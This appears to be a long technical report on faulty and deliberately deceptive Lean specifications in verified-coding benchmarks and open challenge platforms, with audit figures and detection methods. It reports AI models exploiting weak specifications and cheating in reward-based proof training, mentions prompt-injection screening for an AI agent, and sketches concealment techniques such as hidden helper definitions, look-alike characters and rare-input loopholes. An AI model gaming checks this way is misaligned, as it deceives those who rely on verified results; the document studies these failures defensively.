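The reverse mistake, writing a requirement as a condition, weakens a specification. Problem 24 should require the result to be a divisor of the input, but it only states what must hold if the result is one. A program that returns 0 never meets that condition, so it doesn't have to satisfy anything that depends on it.

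Missing parentheses can do similar damage. Lean applies ∧ before →, and → before ↔. Problem 23 asks for the length of a string, and a simplified version of its error looks like this:

```lean
result = 0 ↔ s = "" ∧ R
```

Here R stands for the clause that determines the length of a non-empty string. The author wanted two separate requirements: the result is 0 exactly when the string is empty, and R holds. Lean parses the line as a single requirement, that the result is 0 exactly when both the string is empty and R holds. For a non-empty string, the right-hand side is false whether or not R holds, so the line only requires that the result not be 0. A program that returns 7 for every non-empty string passes. Lean prints no warning because both readings are well-formed.

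### Subtraction, division and default values

A function in Lean has to return something for every input of its type, so Lean's libraries assign values to expressions that mathematics leaves undefined. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. Any number divided by 0 is 0, and so is the square root of a negative real number. These conventions keep statements short, and the library's theorems include the conditions they need to be true. An author who forgets the conventions can write a specification that says something different from what they meant.

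One FormalMath problem compares two sets. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole numbers a and b. The task is to prove that M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, which changes the first few values of N:

| b | b² − 4b + 5 | The same expression in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
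| 5 | 10 | 10 |

In Lean, N no longer contains 2, which is in M (take a = 1), so the theorem is false. N is now a proper subset of M, which reverses the original relation. A reader comparing the formula in the Lean file with the one in the description would see no difference.

A division by zero can come from an innocent choice of numbering. One textbook exercise in the audit asks for a proof that

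> (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)² ≤ (1·a₁² + … + n·aₙ²)(b₁²/1 + … + bₙ²/n).

The Lean version numbers the terms from 0, so the first term of one factor is 0·a² and the first term of the other is b²/0. Lean evaluates both to 0. With a single pair of numbers, both equal to 1, the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0.

In coding challenges, these conventions often affect inputs that the author never considered. CLEVER's problem 66 asks for the sum of the character codes of a string's capital letters, which should be 0 for an empty string. The specification looks up the first character even when there isn't one, and Lean supplies its default character, "A", with code 65, so the specification requires 0 to equal 65. Problem 153 ranks names by their number of capital letters minus their number of small letters, but it subtracts in natural numbers, so negative scores become 0 and those names appear to tie.

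### Descriptions with more than one reading

A specification can differ from a reader's interpretation without being wrong if the problem description allows both. Sosso and colleagues classify 13 CLEVER problems this way. Problem 21, for example, asks for a list of numbers to be rescaled so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The description does not cover lists whose numbers are all equal, so an author may exclude them with a precondition or specify an output for them.

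Most of these differences concern unusual inputs or missing preconditions. Sosso and colleagues had Claude label every disagreement in which both specifications seemed defensible, and 73 of the 142 labels were of this kind. Others concerned the output, such as whether a filtered list must keep its original order. In all these cases the description allows more than one relation between inputs and outputs, and the author can usually fix that by adding a sentence.

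Reviewers do not always agree on whether a specification is wrong or reflects a defensible choice. Feng and colleagues list CLEVER's problems 29 and 30 as underspecified because their tests look for a second output that the specification accepts, and both reference specifications accept the right elements in any order. Sosso and colleagues consider the same two specifications defensible. They count problem 27, which asks for upper and lower case to be swapped, as an error because its reference specification checks only the case of each letter and so allows "ab" to become "XY". Elsewhere in the same paper, they call this reading uncommon but defensible. "Error" seems the better label, since hardly anyone who asked for a case swap would accept "XY".

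A description can also be impossible to satisfy when read literally. Problem 32 is to find a root of a polynomial, and the required program signature returns a rational number, but the polynomial x³ + 2 has a real root and no rational one. The reference requires only an approximate root. The description never mentions approximation, and the AI agents in the audit all wrote specifications that require an exact root.

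Finally, the description may be false. In ProverBench, a set of 325 problems, a formula for the solutions of an equation had two variables swapped. Published research has this problem too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents 50 theorems from a leading journal, written in Lean. An audit found that in seven cases the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

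### The audit of five Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched automatically for such errors in miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Other researchers have copied, translated and corrected these collections, so the audit covered 13 released variants with 10,318 problems in total.

The checkers examine compiled statements for risky patterns. When one finds a division by b, for example, it tries to prove from the statement's assumptions that b is not 0, and reports the division only if it fails. Others search for values that make the theorem false, try to derive a contradiction from its assumptions, or look for added axioms.

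The checkers produced 4,833 findings across 10,318 problems. The share of faulty problems is not simply the ratio of the two, 47%, because many findings are only warnings and some are false alarms. For example, the checker may not notice that b belongs to a type containing only positive numbers. One statement can also trigger several findings, and many statements appear in more than one variant. Two of the seven miniF2F variants contain the same statements, sorted differently into training and test sets, and each contributes 74 findings. There are also faults the checkers cannot detect, such as an author writing "smallest" where the description has "largest".

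The audit reports a machine-checkable certificate for 398 findings. Exactly half of these are declarations in ProverBench that add an axiom, which is a serious flaw in a benchmark but does not show that anyone mistranslated a problem. Another 79 findings are counterexamples, concrete values for which the theorem fails.

Even the certified findings don't measure the error rate. The checkers certified only five errors in the original ProofNet problems. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports that a closer inspection of ProofNet's Lean 4 versions found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries, or 32%. To find most of ProofNet's errors, someone evidently has to compare the Lean statement with the description.

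### Half of CLEVER's reference specifications

Sosso and colleagues made that comparison for all of CLEVER, using three AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent wrote its own specification from a problem's description, then tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. If it could not, it had to argue that the reference was wrong, that its own version was wrong, or that both were reasonable.

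The researchers combined Claude's results into one verdict per problem and checked its arguments. They judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications flawed and sent every finding to the CLEVER team, which accepted them all. GPT-5.4 and Kimi did not contribute to these verdicts, but between them they also found the reference specification at fault in nearly all of the same problems.

| Cause | Specifications | Example |
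|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | The "median" is halfway between the smallest and largest values |
| "And" and "implies" confused | 15 | No output is possible when the modulus is 0 |
| Operator precedence | 12 | The length of a string can be any positive number |
| Missing constraint | 8 | Binary digits need not be 0 or 1 |
| Requirement covers invalid inputs | 7 | Malformed text has no permissible output |
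| Natural-number arithmetic | 4 | Negative scores become 0 |
| Access beyond the end of a list or string | 4 | An empty string appears to start with "A" |
| Missing edge case | 4 | A one-element list gets a separator after it |
| Mismatched number types | 3 | An output's length must equal a negative number |
| "Or" clause that is too easy to satisfy | 3 | The "longest" string need not be the longest |
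| "There exists" clause that is too easy to satisfy | 2 | A list of unique elements can be empty |
| Extra restriction | 2 | The tolerance is too small for a rounded answer |

The numbers add up to 85 because five specifications each have two causes. Four problems also had faults in parts that a solver could not change. Two of these four required proving famous conjectures that were open at the time, including the Collatz conjecture.

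In 48 of the 80 flawed references, at least one error came from how people encoded the problem in Lean. Many of these authors probably understood the exercise but got the notation wrong. Claude's specifications almost never contained notation errors, but they sometimes left out a requirement or misinterpreted the problem. In the first run, Claude blamed its own specification on 10 of the 161 problems. That fell to two after the researchers gave it short guidelines. Missing requirements returned when they asked Claude for several readings of each problem.

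The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the agents could compile their work and search Lean's library as they wrote, and they did much of the judging of whether their own specifications were valid. The difference in the kind of error still matters to a platform. A specification that confuses "and" with "implies" is often impossible to satisfy, so solvers will eventually complain. One that lacks a requirement lets wrong solutions pass, and nobody has a reason to look at it again. If authors let models write their specifications, a platform may see fewer impossible challenges but still have the weak ones.

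### VERINA's hand-written specifications

VERINA is another collection of Lean coding problems, with 189 manually curated specifications. Feng and colleagues had a system called LeetProof write new specifications for 188 of the problems, leaving out one whose specifications they could not compare automatically. An AI prover then tried to prove each new specification equivalent to the original, and the researchers inspected the cases where it failed.

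The two versions were equivalent for 150 problems. For 17 more, they differed only in defensible ways, such as a slightly broader precondition or a different reading of a vague description. VERINA's specification was defective in 16 cases. Twelve of these specifications accepted incorrect outputs, and four described the wrong behaviour. The VERINA team acknowledged 15 of the defects and was still reviewing the last.

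LeetProof's specification was at fault in the remaining five cases. Two added a restriction not in the description, such as a rule for breaking ties. The other three were wrong because they were too strict in some edge case, whereas Claude's errors in the CLEVER audit were mostly omissions. The errors probably differ because LeetProof tests each draft for unintended outputs before accepting it, which removes weak specifications but leaves over-strict ones that happen to pass their test cases.

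### Effects on benchmark scores

An impossible problem lowers every solver's score. To measure this, Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried two provers on 20 statements that their checkers had shown to be faulty. Neither solved any, because the statements were unprovable. After the researchers corrected the statements by hand, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. The sample is small, but it shows that some of the failures recorded in a benchmark came from faulty statements of problems that these provers could solve.

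Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores. ProofNet#, a corrected edition of ProofNet, restores requirements missing from the original, and the provers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested solved fewer of the repaired statements. Outside benchmarks, an AI system solved one of Paul Erdős's problems in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. Because other specification errors lower scores, a benchmark may have a plausible overall score while many of its individual results are wrong.

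CLEVER shows both effects. A problem counts as solved only if the model's specification is provably equivalent to the reference specification and its program provably meets the reference. By that standard, the best agent in the audit solved 59 of 161 problems. Sosso and colleagues then measured how often an agent could write a valid specification of its own and prove a program correct against it. Excluding four problems with faults in their fixed parts, Claude did so for 151 of 157, so much of the apparent difficulty had come from the references.

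Of the 104 programs that Claude proved correct against CLEVER's references, 34 were for problems that the audit had marked as flawed, so they may not do what the descriptions ask. Claude succeeded on 13 of the 17 problems where the error had weakened the specification, but on only 21 of the other 64 flawed problems.

CLEVER's equivalence test has a loophole as well. It requires a proof that a program satisfies one specification on all inputs exactly when it satisfies the other on all inputs. If no program can satisfy either specification, the two count as equivalent, even if they have nothing else in common. Claude obtained two proofs this way. Comparing the specifications separately for each input would prevent this.

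### From curated benchmarks to open platforms

The same mechanisms should cause errors on any platform that uses Lean. Natural-number subtraction works the same way whether the author is a volunteer or a professor, and Lean doesn't warn about missing parentheses in either case.

The error rates are much less likely to apply elsewhere, partly because they depend on how hard somebody looked. Feng and colleagues found problems in 18 CLEVER entries by random testing, whereas Sosso and colleagues found 80 flawed references by comparing specifications. Experts preparing *VeriContest* (2026), a set of 1,006 competitive programming problems with specifications for verified Rust code, corrected 132 of them, or 13%. The *Annals* dataset contains 50 statements that were written and reviewed by hand, and an AI audit then found mistakes in 11. Both projects corrected these errors before release, but a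 platform that publishes a challenge as soon as its author submits it has no stage for doing so.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public repository of mathematical statements in Lean, which provides the closest thing to a count of errors in open contributions. Anyone may contribute, but someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review each addition. According to the *Annals* dataset's paper, the repository contained 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026 and had accepted 511 fixes for misformalisations. If each fix corrected a different statement, about 14% of the statements had been wrong. The true share could be lower, since some statements may have needed several fixes, or higher, since some errors are still undiscovered.

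No comparable figure seems to exist for the Arena. GasStationManager reported that users had submitted new challenges within days of the launch, but did not count the faulty ones. At the time, the site accepted challenges that did not compile, so its rate of faulty challenges could well exceed that of a repository with expert review. However, CLEVER specifies exercises that other people wrote, while an Arena author often describes and specifies their own problem. That should reduce misreadings, but it would not prevent errors caused by Lean's notation and arithmetic.

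The Arena could measure its own rate of faulty challenges. Reviewers would draw a random sample, write a new specification for each challenge from its description alone, and investigate every difference, much as Sosso and colleagues did. If the reviewers found 20 faulty challenges in a sample of 100, the rate for the whole site would probably be between 13% and 29%.

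## Specifications written to deceive

A hostile author can deliberately leave out a clause that an honest author might omit by accident. The hostile author also chooses where the gap goes, and can write a description that draws attention away from it.

### What a hostile author could gain

An author who wants a platform to certify faulty code needs a specification with a gap that permits the fault. The author or an accomplice then submits the faulty program with a valid proof. The deception is harder to notice if the specification also accepts correct programs, because honest solvers then pass and have no reason to complain, and their solutions make the challenge look sound.

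An author can also use a weak specification to collect a reward through an accomplice, though it should look hard to satisfy. Honest solvers work on the real problem while the accomplice, who knows the shortcut, submits a trivial program. A vacuous specification works equally well if the contradiction in its assumptions is hard to find. The scheme makes money only if someone else, such as a sponsor who asked the author to write the specification, funds at least part of the reward, because an author who funded all of it would only get their own money back.

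An author who wants to waste solvers' effort can write a specification that no program can meet. Solvers would soon notice an obvious contradiction, so it is better for the author if the specification is impossible to meet on only one obscure input. The author could also make the proof depend on an open conjecture, as two CLEVER problems did by accident. With an impossible specification, an author can advertise a large bounty with no risk of having to pay it.

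An author who wants a reputation may not need a faulty specification. If a platform gives authors credit for every challenge that somebody solves, the author can post fifty trivial challenges with faithful specifications and solve them from other accounts, a simple Sybil attack (one person posing as many). A weak or vacuous specification helps mainly by making an easy challenge look hard.

To plant bad training data, an attacker needs a weak specification and a wrong program for models to imitate. On the Arena, which GasStationManager built to supply training data, the attack doesn't require anyone to run the program or pay for it. The attacker can also spread the same kind of gap across many unrelated challenges, none of which looks important by itself.

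### A money transfer with a missing clause

Suppose a challenge asks for a function that moves an amount of money from one account to another:

```lean
def transfer (bal : String → Nat) (src dst : String) (amt : Nat) :
    String → Nat := sorry

theorem transfer_spec (bal : String → Nat) (src dst : String) (amt : Nat)
    (h₁ : src ≠ dst) (h₂ : 0 < amt) (h₃ : amt ≤ bal src) :
    transfer bal src dst amt dst = bal dst + amt := sorry
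```

Here `bal` gives the balance of every account before the transfer, and the function returns the balances afterwards. The theorem assumes that the two accounts differ, that the amount is positive and that the sender has enough money. It concludes that the receiver's balance rises by exactly the amount transferred.

This looks complete because the assumptions cover the cases a careful programmer would worry about, and the conclusion is an exact equation. The name `transfer` also leads readers to assume that the money leaves the sender's account, but the name has no effect on what the kernel checks.

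Suppose Ann has 100, Ben has 20 and Cy has 5, and Ann sends Ben 30. All of these programs satisfy the theorem:

| Program | Ann | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers the money correctly | 70 | 50 | 5 |
| Pays the receiver and changes nothing else | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Also gives Cy the rest of the sender's money | 0 | 50 | 75 |
| Empties every account except the receiver's | 0 | 50 | 0 |

A proof certifies that Ben ends up with 50. It certifies nothing about Ann or Cy.

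Requiring the total to stay the same would rule out the second and fourth programs, but the program that robs Ann for Cy's benefit keeps the total at 125. Requiring Ann's balance to fall by 30 would stop that program too, but another could still move Cy's money to a fourth person. The specification needs a clause for the sender and one for everybody else:

```lean
    transfer bal src dst amt src = bal src - amt ∧
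    ∀ a, a ≠ src → a ≠ dst → transfer bal src dst amt a = bal a
```

Verification researchers call the second line a frame condition, a statement of what must not change. Honest authors often forget frame conditions because they assume a payment leaves everyone else's accounts alone, so a hostile author who omits one can plausibly claim to have forgotten it.

Even with these clauses, the specification is incomplete. If Ann tries to send 500, the assumption `h₃` is false, so the program could change anyone's balance in any way and still meet the specification. A full specification would also require the program to leave all balances unchanged when it refuses a transfer, or when sender and receiver are the same.

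### Statements that look different from what they mean

In the transfer theorem the gap is in plain view. An author can make it harder to find by moving part of the meaning into a helper definition, perhaps hundreds of lines above the theorem. Suppose the theorem also requires `OnlyTheseChanged`, which the author defines like this:

```lean
def OnlyTheseChanged (before after : String → Nat) (src dst : String) :
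    Prop := ∀ a, (a = src ∨ a = dst) → after a ≠ before a
```

The name suggests that no other account changed, but the formula requires the sender's and receiver's balances to change and places no condition on anyone else's. A reviewer who tries the program that never charges Ann will be reassured to see it fail, but the program that gives Ann's savings to Cy still passes. If someone notices, the author can say they wrote the implication backwards, which is a common mistake.

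Authors can also reuse names and symbols. Besides the trick orderings already mentioned, a Lean file can redefine `+` or define its own `Perm`, which may differ in meaning from the library's `List.Perm`. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a proof that 1 + 1 = 3 in ACL2, another proof assistant. The proof changes the meaning of "plus" and uses a feature that lets users take responsibility for soundness. The post addresses the objection that anyone would read such a file carefully if a coworker sent it by assuming that the coworkers are AIs with a tendency to cheat.

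A contributor can also use look-alike characters to deceive reviewers. Lean allows Greek letters in names, and in most fonts a Greek omicron looks the same as a Latin "o", so two different definitions can have names that look identical.

The general problem is older than Lean. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) divided it into two questions. A machine can answer the formal question, "Is it a theorem?" The other question, "What theorem is it?", is informal because answering it means comparing a formula with an idea that nobody has formalized. A person has to read the theorem's statement, any assumptions the proof relies on, and every definition the statement uses directly or indirectly, but can skip the rest of the proof.

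Pollack thought that this reading was no harder than the same step in believing an ordinary proof. That seems right only if the author is honest, because readers rely on the author's explanation, which Pollack describes as pointing out "what the author of the proof wants the reader to see". A hostile author will leave the gap out of that explanation.

Pollack also noticed that people read a formula as a displayed string of characters, while the checker works on an internal representation of it. If readers misunderstand how the two correspond, a reliable kernel doesn't help them. Pollack therefore wanted every trustworthy checker to support a simple official syntax.

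Wiedijk (2012), in *Pollack-inconsistency*, turned this concern into a test and showed that many proof assistants failed it. Kubota, the developer of the proof checker R0, summarized the test as requiring a system to correctly read back any formula it has printed. HOL Light and Isabelle were among the systems Wiedijk examined. A system that printed "true" as "false" and made the opposite swap when reading would still pass, so Adams (2016), in *HOL Zero's Solutions for Pollack-Inconsistency*, also considered whether the printed text shows the right formula.

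Kubota pointed out that both researchers had played the part of a malicious user, and thought that protection against such users was desirable but probably achievable only in less interactive checkers. Lean's flexible notation is one of its attractions, so a platform that uses Lean has to work around the problem. It can show reviewers an expanded version of each statement, with full names and no special notation. This would expose a private `Perm` or a redefined `≤`, but the backwards implication in `OnlyTheseChanged` would be just as hard to notice as before.

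### The Underhanded C Contest

The Underhanded C Contest gave prizes for code that looks innocent but secretly misbehaves. Tasks before 2015 included miscounting votes and skimming money from financial transactions. In 2015, entrants had to write a program for use in a nuclear disarmament treaty. The program compared the radiation from a warhead with a reference pattern and output whether the two matched. It had to work properly in general but approve a fake warhead under conditions that a cheating country could arrange.

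*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports more than 40 entries. The rules gave more points for short, readable code and for bugs that could plausibly pass as innocent mistakes. About a third of the entries relied on "not a number", a special value produced by dividing zero by zero. Testing whether this value is below a threshold always returns false, so a program that rejects a warhead only when its score is below the threshold will approve one whose score is "not a number". Few of these entries made the shortlist, partly because experienced programmers are suspicious of any division without a check for zero.

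The winner, Linus Åkesson, reused a type name. In one of the program's files, `float_t` meant an 8-byte number, but another file used the definition from C's standard mathematics library, which made it a 4-byte number. The comparison function therefore misread its input. It processed only half of the spectrum and compressed the differences between large and small values, so a fake with very little plutonium could pass. No line in either file was suspicious by itself. According to Åkesson's *Faking Fissile Material* (2016), the whole program is 66 lines long.

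The contest shows that a skilled author can hide a serious fault in a file short enough to read in a few minutes. It doesn't show how often reviewers miss such faults, because the judges knew that every entry was malicious and could read the entrants' explanations. Most specifications for coding challenges are shorter than 66 lines, which makes them easier to review. But their reviewers also have to notice missing clauses, whereas a fault in a C program is always somewhere in the code.

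Telling reviewers that the author may be lying also changes how they work. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) describes a review of voting software in which Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner inserted a bug and told the reviewers which 100 lines to search. Yee and Wagner warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. To save time, they promised to answer honestly any factual question that the reviewers could in principle check themselves, such as how the code behaves when it runs. The same rule would suit conversations with challenge authors. Reviewers could accept an author's word about which library a definition comes from, but they should work out for themselves whether the specification is complete.

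### Paradigm's Spec Hunt

In July 2026, Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, published a specification and invited anyone to find errors in it. The specification is a Lean model of Solidity, the most popular language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Solidity has no official formal specification apart from the behaviour of its compiler, solc. The model is part of a project to build a verified compiler. According to Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, AI agents wrote all the code and no human read any of it.

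Under the rules in Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge*, an entrant submits a Solidity program and says which function to call with which inputs. The contest software runs that call twice, once with the real compiler and once in the Lean model. It compares whether the call succeeds, what it returns, which events it logs and what it stores. Any difference counts except in features that the rules exclude, such as the fee for running the program. Entrants may say what difference they expect, but the verdict depends only on what the software measures.

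An AI agent reviews each difference, corrects the model and gives the entrant one point, which is the only prize. If the same correction also removes the difference in a later entry, that entry counts as a duplicate. Robinson (2026), in *solidity-lean divergence*, submitted a program that differed from earlier finds only in the operations it combined, and received no point.

Paradigm's *Break the Formal Semantics* lists 61 confirmed finds from 306 attempts for the leading entrant, and 259 from 963 for the top ten combined, a success rate of about 27%. Some finds were coverage gaps, where the model rejects a program that the real compiler accepts. Others were soundness gaps, where the model runs the program but gives a wrong answer. *d204 push-after-dangling-write deep-clears (WS2 residue)* (Robinson, 2026) reports a soundness gap in which the model erased old data when a program lengthened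 an array, while the real compiler only increased the array's length. Paradigm reviewed and credited that entry within an hour.

These results are strong evidence that motivated outsiders can find hundreds of errors that a specification's makers missed. But the entrants could compare the model with a working compiler. Most challenge writers have only an ordinary-language description, so no automatic check can confirm a reported error. Spec Hunt also awards only points. When money is at stake, someone who finds a gap may exploit it instead of reporting it.

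Paradigm runs a second contest in which entrants make the compiler's output cheaper to run while still proving the same theorem. The rules include no separate check for broken behaviour because, as Paradigm puts it, "the theorem is the only referee". In announcing the two contests, however, Paradigm warned that submissions will probably be able to exploit subtle gaps in the verification. It also reported that people had to judge which changes to the specification were acceptable while building the compiler, and that leaving this to AI agents tended to produce drift or cheating.

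In Spec Hunt, however, an AI agent edits the specification, though it can refer difficult cases to a human. Paradigm screens each submission for prompt injection (hidden text that gives instructions to an AI) before the agent sees it. Without an effective screen, an entrant might take control of the agent and use it to write part of the specification.

### A bet on expert attention

In 2026, two formal methods specialists, Max and Thomas, made the bet mentioned earlier about whether a flawed AI-written proof will pass Comparator and fool experts for 48 hours. The loser will pay $256 to the winner's chosen charity.

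Max is betting that it will happen. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and models trained on rewards often learn to cheat. Max thinks some may have done so already, since it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found their bugs in Lean during a deliberate search or while trying to cheat in training.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would expose a false proof in time. Programs that tamper with Lean need unusual commands, which reviewers can search for, and most exploits break when somebody examines them in a different way. In the fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, for example, writing the malformed data type as ordinary source code produced an error.

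Thomas's arguments are persuasive for attacks on Lean itself but much less so for misleading specifications, which Thomas admits the analysis barely covers. The transfer theorem has no malformed parts or unusual commands, so any tool that inspects it will display the same correct but incomplete equation. Both bettors want people to be as suspicious of new definitions as they already are of new axioms.

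The outcome will reveal little about ordinary coding challenges in any case, because few of them will ever get two days of expert attention.

### Which attacks have happened

No public case seems to exist of an author deliberately posting a deceptive specification on an open platform for verified code. The evidence for related attacks varies:

| Attack | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A solver exploits a weak specification | AI models have done this in benchmarks |
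| Someone makes a false theorem look proved | Experts have done this repeatedly, as demonstrations |
| A programmer hides misbehaviour in readable code | Contest entrants have done this on request |
| An impossible specification wastes solvers' effort | Honest authors have caused this by accident |
| An author uses a weak specification to certify faulty code or collect a reward | Possible, with no known case |
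| An author builds a reputation with trivial challenges | Possible, with no known case on such a platform |
| An author plants training data through weak specifications | Possible, with no known case |

The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because the Arena is small and offers little to steal, nobody seems to have audited its challenges, and a successful deception would look like an honest mistake.

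Readers can rarely tell from a specification's text whether a gap is deliberate, because an honest author and a hostile one could write the same file. Honest mistakes are also common. Suppose one author in 100 is hostile and always leaves a gap, while honest authors leave gaps in 9% of their challenges, the share of specifications that Bursuc and colleagues judged too weak in their sample. If everyone posts equally often, only about one weak specification in ten comes from a hostile author.

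Some features of a file are harder to explain as mistakes than others. An author can easily forget a frame condition, but hardly anyone types a Greek omicron in the middle of an English word by accident, or redefines `≤` on the natural numbers without a reason. The author's behaviour can be even more informative. It is suspicious if a new account exploits an obscure gap minutes after the challenge appears, and more so if this happens with several challenges by the same author. A single quick solution proves little, because AI provers find such gaps on their own.

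Honest mistakes should also be fairly random. One commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* writes the main theorem statements with as little AI assistance as possible, hoping that any errors will be random and not adversarial. If an author's errors keep benefiting the same person, chance is a poor explanation. A platform needs several challenges from an author before it can see this pattern, but it can correct a weak specification as soon as someone finds the gap, whatever the author intended.

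## Testing a specification before and after solvers see it

A platform can search for gaps before it publishes a challenge, and solvers can report the ones it missed. Both are easier if the author writes the specification as a condition on any output or any function, and not only on the solver's. For the repaired sorting challenge, that looks like this:

```lean
def Sorts (xs ys : List Nat) : Prop :=
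  List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ys ∧ List.Perm ys xs

def Spec (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, Sorts xs (f xs)
```

`Sorts` is a condition on one input and one output, and `Spec` is a condition on a whole function. Solvers still have to write `mySort` and prove `Spec mySort`, but a tester can now try `Sorts` on other outputs and `Spec` on other functions.

### Right and wrong examples

The simplest test uses an example for which somebody already knows the correct verdict. Agarwal and colleagues divide such examples into four groups, shown here for the binary search task from earlier (find the leftmost position of k in a sorted array, or return −1):

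| Example | Correct verdict | Fault revealed by a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20 | Valid input | Precondition too narrow, so the specification is weak |
| [3, 2, 3], k = 2 | Invalid input | Precondition too broad, so the specification is over-strict |
| [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 24, output −1 | Right output | Postcondition too demanding, so the specification is over-strict |
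| [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20, output 3 | Wrong output (the leftmost 20 is at position 1) | Postcondition too generous, so the specification is weak |

Testing a specification against a single correct example is enough to catch some errors. *CODESPECBENCH* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to replace every full stop in an internet address with "[.]". A model's specification required that replacement but also required the result to contain no full stops, so it rejected every correct answer.

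A computer can't always evaluate a specification, even on a single example, because the specification may contain "for every" or "there exists" over infinitely many values. Agarwal and colleagues' tool first tries to prove that the specification accepts the example, then tries to prove that it rejects it. If both attempts fail and the ranges are finite, the tool translates the specification into ordinary code and runs it. Some specifications can't be checked against a single input and output. For example, testing "applying f twice gives the same result as applying it once" requires a whole function.

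Agarwal and colleagues used such examples to build Verus-SpecBench, a benchmark of 581 specification-writing tasks from the contest site Codeforces. Many of the examples come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs. If Codeforces ruled the input invalid, the precondition should exclude it. If the input was valid and the attacked program gave a wrong answer, the postcondition should exclude that answer. On average, a task has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs.

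The best model in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 58%, but it would have scored 77% if the tests had used only valid inputs and correct outputs. An author who tests a specification only on the sample answers from the problem description will therefore miss many faults. Being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee a correct specification either, since GPT-5.3-Codex wrote correct Python programs for 153 of 187 problems whose specifications it had got wrong.

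Few platforms have a collection of hacks, so other projects generate their own wrong examples. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), each of the 946 problems in VeriContest's main set comes with altered cases that a correct specification must reject. Chen and colleagues had three language models write programs for each problem and kept every output that differed from the reference answer, about 67 per problem. This method would mark a valid alternative answer as wrong, so they first removed 147 tasks that seemed to have several right answers.

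They also had models propose invalid inputs and used an online judge to confirm that the inputs were invalid. About 80% of those they analysed had the wrong format or a value out of range, and only 3.4% broke a condition that relates several inputs. The money transfer challenge has two such conditions: the accounts must differ, and the sender must have enough money. Examples generated this way would rarely test either condition.

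### Random testing

Property-based testing generates many random values and checks a condition on each. LeetProof, the specification writer by Feng and colleagues, does this with the Lean library Plausible. A language model drafts a specification along with about ten correct examples. For each example, LeetProof checks that the input meets the precondition and the output meets the postcondition, then searches for a different output that also meets the postcondition.

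The search tries random outputs and small changes to the correct output. It flips a true or false value, adds a small amount to a number, or changes, deletes or inserts an element of a list. In the sorting challenge, the correct output for [3, 1, 2] is [1, 2, 3]. Deleting the 2 gives [1, 3], which the ascending-only specification accepts, so the test exposes the missing clause.

The search treats each input as having only one right output, so it raises false alarms when there are several. It also has trouble with "there exists" claims, because refuting one can require trying every possible value. Feng and colleagues extended Plausible to look for a finite range in these cases. If the search finds nothing, that is evidence but not a proof.

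In the VERINA comparison, a language model had already approved seven of LeetProof's faulty drafts. Random testing caught two of them, and the other five were the over-strict specifications mentioned earlier. Tests built on a model's own examples can't reveal a restriction that those examples satisfy.

Random testing is fast, however, and found 13 defects in VERINA's own specifications in nine minutes. Proving equivalence with a second set of specifications took about eight hours and raised the total to 16. Random testing can miss many more defects than that. In CLEVER, it found problems in 18 entries, while Sosso and colleagues' full comparison found 80 faulty specifications.

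Suppose a fraction f of the possible test inputs would reveal a fault, and the tester draws n inputs independently. Each draw misses the fault with probability 1 − f, so the probability that all of them miss it is

> (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 1/1000 and n is 1000, the chance of missing the fault is about 37%. Reducing it to 1% takes 4,603 tests. Weak specifications are harder to catch, because the tester also has to produce a wrong output that the specification accepts. If this happens with probability g on each revealing input, the chance of missing the fault is (1 − fg)ⁿ. With f = 1/100 and g = 1/10, a thousand tests again miss it about 37% of the time.

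Honest mistakes often concern inputs that testers try anyway, such as 0 or the empty list. A hostile author can choose an input that almost no tester will try. Suppose the author takes the transfer specification with all its clauses and adds one assumption:

```lean
    (h₄ : ¬ (99991 ∣ amt ∧ 99989 ∣ amt))
```

The theorem now places no requirement on transfers whose amount is a multiple of both 99,991 and 99,989. The smallest such amount is 9,998,000,099. If a tester draws amounts evenly from a much larger range, f is about one in ten billion, and a million tests have about one chance in 10,000 of finding the gap. A tester who draws only smaller amounts can't find it. Testing the two constants from the file doesn't help, since neither is a multiple of the other. An accomplice can then submit a program with a valid proof that empties Ann's account when the amount is 9,998,000,099 and works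 normally for every other amount.

A reader would wonder why `h₄` is there, so the author would probably hide it in a helper definition. Tests that analyze the formula don't depend on trying the right amount by luck.

### Searching for contradictions

Ammanamanchi and colleagues include two such tests in their checkers. One tries to derive a contradiction from a theorem's assumptions, which would make the theorem vacuous. The other looks for specific values that make the theorem false. In a coding challenge, the second test would look for an input that meets the precondition but has no permissible output.

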